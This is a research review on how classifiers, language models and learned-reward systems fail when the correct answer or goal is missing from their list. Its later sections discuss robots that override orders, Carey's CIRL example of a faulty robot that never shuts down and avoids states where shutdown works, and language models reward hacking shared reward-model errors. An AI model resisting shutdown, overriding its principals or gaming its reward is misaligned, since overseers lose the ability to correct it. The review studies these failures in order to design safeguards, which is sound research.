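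Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even if known and unseen classes never share an input. This happens when the set of available classifiers has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can reject any given input, and includes classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs. Standard neural networks have a finite VC dimension. Detection is difficult because a finite training set always leaves gaps, and an unseen class could lie in any of them. Detection can become learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs, but the number of possible photographs is far too large for this to help in practice.

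Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, without some assumption about which unseen inputs matter, no method can guarantee better performance than guessing.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of training examples needed may depend on the classes involved. Under this definition, detection is learnable if there is a minimum gap between known and unseen inputs, but a lack of overlap alone is not enough. If every unseen input is more than a known distance τ from every possible known one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It will never accept an unseen input. It may reject many known ones at first, but will reject fewer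 as the training examples fill in the known region. If that region has a limited size, there is also a fixed bound on how many examples the detector needs.

Garov and Chaudhuri found that sufficiently smooth probability densities can replace the gap. They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data has properties like these. For closely related birds, though, the gap has to exist in the features the detector uses. A gap in the photographs is not enough if the encoder discards the details that separate two species.

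These results apply to both ensembles and novelty detectors that learn only from known classes. They rule out a guarantee of good performance on every possible set of unseen birds, though a method may still perform well on a particular set. The theory does not cover ERD or the skin classifier with 68 rare labels, because their training included examples from outside the known classes.

### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

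Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane. They argue that using such a classifier to detect unseen classes is a mistake in principle, because it was trained only to tell known classes apart. If they are right, better scores, larger models and ensembles could reduce the errors but not remove their cause.

One of the two sources of error they separate is information missing from the features, which they estimated by training a linear classifier on labeled images from both known and unseen classes. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unseen ImageNet classes was more than five percentage points below perfect.

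The other source is not knowing which features matter. When the researchers chose the most useful combinations of features for each unseen collection, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required images from the unseen classes, and the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw. An AUROC close to 0.95 means that the largest encoder contains most of the information needed, and a more flexible classifier might extract more of it than a linear one. But a detector has no information about which differences will matter, as expected from the impossibility results. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found shows that a classifier's uncertainty can still be a useful clue, even if it doesn't directly measure whether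 an input belongs to an unseen class.

One argument against ensembles is that more training data removes disagreement between their members, as it did in the two-class example. With unlimited data from the known classes, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, although unseen classes still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. However, the experiment varied only the final layer of a network, and separately trained deep networks may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

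Li and colleagues consider adding a label for "anything else" the most natural repair, but found that its success depends on the training examples, as it did for skin conditions. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

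## Language models choosing from a list without the right answer

An image classifier's last layer fixes its label space, while a language model takes its label space from the prompt. For example, a bank might give a model a customer's message and a list of 77 possible reasons for writing, and ask it to choose the one that fits. If the real reason is not on the list, the model only has to reject the list, and it may still know the reason from training and could name it if the instructions allowed. Such a category is not an unseen class in the strict sense, because it is missing from the permitted answers but not necessarily from what the model can represent.

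Language models often fail to abstain when a list doesn't contain the right answer. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for the sum of an infinite series and gave it ten numbers to choose from. The model calculated about 1.582 and chose 1.581. Kim and Jung then deleted 1.581 and told the model to abstain if no option was correct. It calculated 1.582 again, but chose 1.618 because that was the closest number left.

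A fixed list can also distort answers when there is no objectively right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how models choose between policies in imagined crises. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 on other topics. In those cases, they tended to combine listed policies or attach conditions to them, so the original list had left out answers the models would otherwise have given.

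### Deleting the correct label

In an early test, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, deleted the correct label from three tasks. The first has 1,000 questions about children's stories, with four options each. The second has 1,000 messages to a bank, with 77 labels. In the third, the model picks the missing equation in a research paper from four candidates. The researchers then either added "none-of-them" to the list, mentioned it in the instructions, or gave no hint. The table shows the share of answers they counted as correct.

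| Task | Answered by | Correct label listed | "None" on the list | "None" in the instructions | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 41.3% |
| Stories | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Stories | Humans | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| Bank messages | GPT-4o | 69.4% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Bank messages | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
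| Equations | GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Equations | Claude 3 Opus | 55.4% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The remaining answers included some that models wrote themselves instead of choosing a label from the list. When the correct answer was "Rick" and the options were Bob, James and Stephanie, some models replied "C. Rick", which gives the right name under Stephanie's letter. The researchers counted such a reply as correct when there was no hint, but accepted only "none-of-them" when there was one. Three smaller open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, often wrote their own answers despite the hint.

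The bank and equation tasks were also hard in themselves. GPT-4o mislabeled about 31% of the bank messages even when the correct label was available, and one of the 76 other banking labels on the list may fit a message nearly as well. For the equation task, GPT-4 wrote the incorrect options, and the researchers kept a question only if GPT-4 had mistaken at least one of them for the correct equation. The story task gives the clearest evidence because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus almost always chose the correct answer when it was available.

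A long list may make rejection harder. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that all the language models tested got better at recognizing requests outside the list when the list was shorter.

### Offering "none of the above"

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, and so became the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to the originals, so the presence of the phrase alone did not cause the drops.

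The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem computes an answer and then looks for it on the list, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options, and one always looks best.

People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was correct. Xu's human participants did hardly any worse, probably because the stories contained the answers, so the participants didn't need to guess.

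A confidence threshold would not catch many of the models' mistakes. When "None of the above" became the correct answer, the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave its chosen option fell by only about 0.03 on average across the MMLU subjects. That average includes the questions it got right.

The wording of the option matters as well. Llama 3 8B chose "None of the above" correctly 32.3% of the time, but "Answer not found" only 13.4%. Training the same model on such questions raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. In a system that defers whenever the model picks "none", that drop would mean more unnecessary referrals.

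Offering "none of the above" resembles adding outlier labels to a skin classifier, but doesn't require retraining the model. It is less clear whether larger models use the option better. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, found that larger models were better at rejecting a list of wrong answers, while Tam and colleagues found a large drop in performance at every size.

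### Questions the models had already solved

A model that chooses a wrong option after the right one is removed may not have known the answer. Kim and Jung therefore looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly all three times. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, after removing items with a faulty answer key or a second defensible answer. They told each model that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if none of the choices was correct.

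| Model | Accuracy, correct option listed | Wrong option chosen after deletion, all questions | Wrong option chosen after deletion, questions solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

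The last two columns are close, so not knowing the answer explains little of the failure. Model size doesn't explain all of it either, since Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a rate of 8.6% on questions it had solved. However, about a quarter of its responses after deletion were incomplete or unusable.

The instructions mattered much more than the penalty. Changing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 made almost no difference. When the prompt only gave the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved. The rate was 32.5% when the prompt told it to abstain if unsure, and 9.1% when the prompt told it to abstain if no choice was correct. An operator who wants a model to report a missing label should therefore ask for that directly instead of telling it to abstain when unsure.

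Mathematics is probably a favorable case. On 340 questions from many subjects, with three options left after the correct one was deleted, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had solved. However, the tested models are not the strongest available at the end of 2026, and Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, so current flagship models may do better.

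### Agreement between different models

Polling several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on MMLU, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

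Models from the same company agreed more, but using models from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. More accurate models had more similar errors even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities. If p₁(*o*) and p₂(*o*) are the probabilities that two models give to option *o*, their observed agreement is

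c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(*o*) p₂(*o*)

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. To correct for this, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two independent models that spread the rest evenly over *n* − 1 wrong options would have an agreement of

c_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1)

The measure, called CAPA, is the excess agreement as a share of the most there could be:

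CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree at a rate of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If the observed agreement rate is 0.8, CAPA is 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty accounted for only a little of the rise.

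Both baselines assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is seldom true. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should instead compare agreement with how tempting each wrong option is to other models. *FinExam-10K* (2026) supports this with hard finance questions, on which the most popular wrong option typically drew 92% of the wrong votes, against 61% expected by chance, but examiners deliberately write wrong options around common mistakes. The cause hardly matters for deferral, since a unanimous wrong answer goes unreviewed either way.

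Label definitions can also lead models to the same mistake. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that sort documents by a written codebook. Different models repeated the same mismatches where the codebook defined a category inconsistently. When it left a judgment open, two models resolved it differently, and their disagreement could reveal the problem.

Each extra model adds less when the models' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), ten such judges are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones.

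A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rule that deferred unless all 15 agreed would have accepted wrong answers on at most 1.6% of questions, though it would also have deferred many that most models got right.

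Other tests also found few unanimous errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, but they all gave the same wrong answer to only one of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading errors.

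These results support polling when the right answer is on the list. Much of the protection comes from models that answer correctly and break the unanimity. A list without the right answer removes that protection, unless the models can answer "none".

### Repeated answers from one model

Asking one model the same question many times is cheaper than asking several models, but it mostly measures how strongly that model prefers an answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed sets of 50 answers to questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 88% and 36%. The correct option was always on the list, although Ding notes that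 some of the answer keys may be wrong.

Some of this agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options between samples could therefore reveal some false agreement with almost no extra computation.

Sampled answers that all agree can still be wrong more often than right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines sets of eight answers to medical questions, apparently drawn from one model. On the hardest collection, the first vote was unanimous for 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous votes were wrong. Telling the model to argue against its answer changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Retrieving evidence against the answer and showing it to the model overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous votes and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

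Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Given how often each model picked each letter when wrong, about five matches would be expected by chance. Each model's own samples tended to agree strongly on these shared errors, so adding the second model would not have exposed them.

### Several models and a missing label

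No published study appears to have given several models a list without the right label and counted how often they all chose the same wrong one. The claim that models will often agree on a wrong label in this situation is therefore an inference from separate experiments.

The closest test is in *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). One model invented a concept, wrote a four-option question about it and marked one option as correct. A second model, given only the question and its options, then chose an answer. No option was actually correct, since the concept did not exist. Across 13 models, the second model chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The match rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question. Some of the agreement came from clues in the wording, since the marked option was often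 the longest, but no simple clue explained all of it. The test compares one model's answer with another's answer key, so it doesn't show how often a whole panel would agree.

Kim and Jung's results give a rough range for how often all three models in a panel would choose a wrong option. On the same 1,118 questions, GPT-5 did so 11.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 9.9%. If these failures were independent, all three models would fail together on about three questions. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, that number would be about 110. To be unanimous, the models would also have to choose the same wrong option.

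There are reasons to expect considerable overlap between models' wrong choices. Models that compute 1.582 and pick the nearest number on the list will all pick 1.618, and they will agree more reliably the better they are at arithmetic. But the studies of correlated errors mostly concern questions that models could not answer. Here the models usually know the answer but fail to reject the list. That failure may depend more on how each company trained its model to follow instructions, and could differ more between companies.

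Researchers could settle this with the same data by comparing the models' answers question by question. Until then, an operator who polls several models has good reason to offer "none of the above" and to defer to a human if even one model chooses it. The newest models Kim and Jung tested rejected the list on roughly 80% to 90% of the mathematics questions, so this rule would often send such cases to a human.

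## Learned goals when the right goal is missing from the list

A list of possible goals can be incomplete in the same way as a list of possible answers. Instead of a fixed goal, some systems keep several *candidate reward functions*, each a guess at how a person would score the possible outcomes, and ask the person when the candidates recommend different actions. Taylor and colleagues considered this kind of learner in 2016. It depends on realizability, the assumption that the correct reward function is among the candidates. If every candidate omits something the person values, they can all recommend an action that destroys it, and the system won't ask the person first.

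### A jigsaw puzzle on the floor

Suppose a cleaning robot has three plans for a room where someone has left a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the floor. The robot is told that people care about time and dust, but not how much each matters, so it has three candidate rules for scoring a plan. Each rule adds the minutes the plan takes to the units of dust it leaves, with the dust multiplied by 1 in the first rule, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The lowest score is best. The person's true score is the minutes plus twice the dust, plus 20 if the robot ruins the puzzle.

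| Plan | Minutes | Dust left | Cost, dust × 1 | Cost, dust × 2 | Cost, dust × 4 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Vacuum around the puzzle | 14 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Clean only the other half | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 29 | 17 |

Vacuuming everything scores best under all three candidate goals, so the robot asks nothing and ruins the puzzle. Adding more candidates of this kind would not help, because vacuuming everything is faster than going around the puzzle and leaves less dust, so going around it cannot score best under any positive weights on minutes and dust. With a very low weight on dust, cleaning half the room would score best, and adding that candidate would make the robot ask whether time matters more than dust. But if the answer were "dust", the robot would still vacuum everything and ruin the puzzle.

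*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty reward functions into three types. In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. *Ontological* errors use the wrong considerations to capture a concept, and *scope* errors measure the right ones over too small a domain. Candidates that differ only in their weights can correct misweighting, but not ontological or scope errors.

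### Lava that the designer forgot

The obvious remedy is a longer list that includes things the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to generate one automatically. The method treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer had only certain training environments in mind, so the robot should also consider any other reward function that would have led to similar behavior there.

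In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let *w̃* be the designer's weights and φ̃ the average features of the routes that a robot with those weights takes in the training environment *M̃*. The probability that the true weights are *w* is then

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*ᵀφ̃) / *Z̃*(*w*)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and *Z̃*(*w*) adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done in the same environment. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer chose. The evidence therefore doesn't change the probability of any possible weight for lava.

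The candidates now assign different values to lava, but the robot can use these differences only if it plans cautiously. Suppose a route through one lava cell earns 8 points plus whatever lava is worth, and a detour earns 5. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the lava route earns 8 on average but −2 in the worst case. A robot that maximizes its average score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot maximize its worst-case score, so it would take the detour.

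The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a ready-made feature for each terrain, including lava, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas a robot that took the designer's reward literally might drive straight through it.

Giving the robot a lava feature removes much of the problem, since a designer who forgot about lava probably wouldn't have built a detector for it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The results were nearly as good. Lava produces different measurements from the other terrains, so some of the candidate rewards penalized it even though nobody had named it.

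The method did much worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only the classifier's output. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had to treat lava as one of the three known terrains. If it is certain that a lava cell is a target, every candidate reward function scores the cell as a target, and being cautious about the weights doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that if the features were a cell's red, green and blue values, probably none of the candidate reward functions would represent the true one well.

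So the method creates disagreement about anything that the features can represent but the training environment does not determine. It cannot create disagreement about the puzzle, because minutes and dust are the robot's only features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance.

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which route looks safest, even though it doesn't affect which route is best on average. The researchers got the best results when they measured rewards relative to the features of typical training routes, which makes the robot fall back on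 familiar behavior.

### Corrections that no candidate explains

When a person corrects a robot, the correction can show that the robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup and a person who pushes the arm to keep it away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also lowers the arm, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup carried closer to the table. It uses the push as evidence about which candidate goal is right, without allowing for the possibility that none is.

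Bobu and colleagues' method checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change. Someone who wants the arm lower can push it straight down. A mostly sideways push that lowers it by the same amount takes much more effort, so the person probably had another reason. Let *u* be the actual push, *u\** the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and *k* the number of dimensions of the push. The robot's confidence that its features explain the push is

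β̂ = *k* / [2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u\**‖²)]

For an arm with seven joints, *k* is 7. If the squared effort was 10 and 9 would have been enough, β̂ is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, it is 0.44. The robot converts β̂ into a probability *p* that some candidate explains the push, and scales its learning accordingly:

new weights = old weights − α*p* × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

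When *p* is 1, the robot learns from the push as usual, and when *p* is 0, it ignores the push. The constant α sets how fast the robot learns.

To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm for a stated reason, such as moving it farther from themselves. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). In a user study with 12 people, participants corrected the arm as it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept its behavior significantly closer to what the person wanted than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well.

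Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning something false from the correction but still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the method also covers demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. If a path *x* has features Φ(*x*), and the weights θ say how much each feature costs, the robot assumes that

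P(*x* | θ, β) = exp(−β θᵀΦ(*x*)) / Σ exp(−β θᵀΦ(*x′*))

The sum runs over 1,500 sample paths. A large β means that the person follows θ closely, and a β of zero means that the choice of path looks random. The robot estimates θ and β together and raises a flag if the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ. This rule compares each candidate θ with what the person did, whereas disagreement-based deferral compares the candidates with one another. The rule can therefore raise a flag even if all the candidates recommend the same action.

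Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every candidate goal.

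But this success depended on where the arm started. From a different position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people moved the arm close to the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly gave low confidence. Combining all 12 demonstrations still gave some extra weight to the laptop, but with less confidence than when people were actually protecting it.

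The check can also raise a false alarm. Most people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit, and it took all 12 to identify the goal clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people act. They also expect detection to become harder as the list grows, because a longer list will usually contain a goal that explains any single demonstration.

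### Missing features and refused orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does whatever best satisfies those preferences, even if that means disobeying. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys, because it can correct the mistakes.

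This advantage becomes a danger when the robot's model is missing a feature. Suppose the owner of the puzzle tells the cleaning robot to vacuum around it. No positive weights on minutes and dust make that the best plan, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and vacuums everything. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind carries out an order only if some weights in its model would make that order optimal.

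In their simulations, with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of those features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient at first, but the robot still eventually gained the full benefit of correcting the person's mistakes. When designers are unsure which features matter, including too many is therefore safer than including too few.

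A robot can detect from its orders that features are missing. In Milli and colleagues' test, the robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. With the right features, they nearly always would. If they lead to a different action too often, the robot obeys every later order. This raised the robot's reward when features were missing and barely lowered it when they were not.

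The test still works only if other parts of the model are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. The person always orders the good one. Because the robot doesn't distinguish the two, it counts every order as correctly predicted, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

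In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot is unsure what a person wants and learns it from the person's behavior. Earlier work showed that such a robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey shows that a mistake in the reward function can remove this reason.

In his example, the person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore chooses the risky action whatever θ is, and no order can change that. When θ is 1, the real result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected total. Even with perfect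 choices in all other cases, the expected total is about −1.05.

Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot still concludes that it should continue under either value of θ. As in the puzzle problem, the robot is uncertain about θ but doesn't consider the possibility that matters. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it does something else. But a faulty robot will avoid states where the command works if it can reach its goal without them. Carey therefore recommends a small, carefully verified shutdown module, together with a design that gives the robot no reason to avoid or disable it.

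In later work, shutdown also depends on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what the person has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result on shutdown in which the system's reward is slightly positive for certain states that people consider catastrophic. Shutdown earns zero from then on, so each of these states has a higher reward than being off.

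### When five reward models share an error

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, but it may find some that people would not like. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*. An ensemble of reward models could prevent it if its members make different mistakes.

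Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report encouraging results. They trained five reward models from one pretrained network and compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four members score an answer at 4 and the fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the combined score is 1. If all five members wrongly score a bad answer at 3, the variance is zero and the combined score stays at 3.

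In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked the best. The ensembles improved the result by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons had the wrong label. Using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing disagreement both prevented overoptimization entirely. With reinforcement learning, they only reduced it, but adding a small penalty (0.01) for drifting from the original language model eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

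A larger reward model, rather than human judges, supplied both the training comparisons and the final scores in these tests, so its ratings counted as the truth. If it had rated long answers higher, longer answers would have counted as an improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five networks differing only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

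This variety made pretraining seeds more useful than fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a summary chosen by the largest reward models beat one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge was again a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. With a separate language model as the judge, the ensembles still did better than single models, but reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking.

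Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that the ensemble had not prevented, and found five:

- Answers from an assistant trained to be helpful increasingly took the form of lists. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had this form, whether people preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half did.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
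- The longest stretch of text they shared with the source also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

The members' own language models developed the same faults, so there would have been little disagreement to penalize. For instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended this preference to summaries far longer than those in its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model shifts toward answers on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the two-class example, the members also agreed most confidently on inputs far out along the one direction they had all learned to use.

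Training for high scores makes this worse. A classifier's ensemble receives whatever images arrive, but a language model in training shifts toward answers that the ensemble overrates. Disagreement among the reward models blocks some of those answers, which leaves the errors they share as the easiest way to a high score. On average, the reward models disagreed more as training went on, so their disagreement was informative, but it didn't cover these five errors.

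Two reward models can give the same answer different scores and still agree on every comparison. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so one model may score every answer to a question 10 points higher than the other does. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each pair of scores to add up to about zero. Without a common zero point, the lowest or median score across models would be meaningless, much as worst-case planning was in Lavaland.

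Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output heads did about as well as three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs and cites evidence that members with small trainable add-ons throughout the network resist reward hacking better than members that differ only in their output heads. It also notes that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases. But members of these lighter ensembles usually share their pretraining, and differences in pretraining were the most useful source of variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Even separate pretraining may not be enough, since language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

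### Tolerating error, adding a catch-all and checking the fit

One theoretical remedy is agnostic KWIK learning, which tolerates some error instead of assuming that one candidate is correct. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* shows that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but that learning can be "substantially slower" even on simple problems. This is likely because a tolerant learner cannot discard a candidate after one wrong prediction, so asking a question after an "I don't know" may not shorten the list.

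Tolerating errors does not recover the missing value either. In the puzzle example, every candidate has a cost of 10 for vacuuming everything, but the true cost is 30. A learner that accepts errors of up to 20 could keep predicting 10 and still count as correct. Agnostic learning is suitable when the best candidate on the list is slightly wrong everywhere, but not when it is badly wrong about what matters most.

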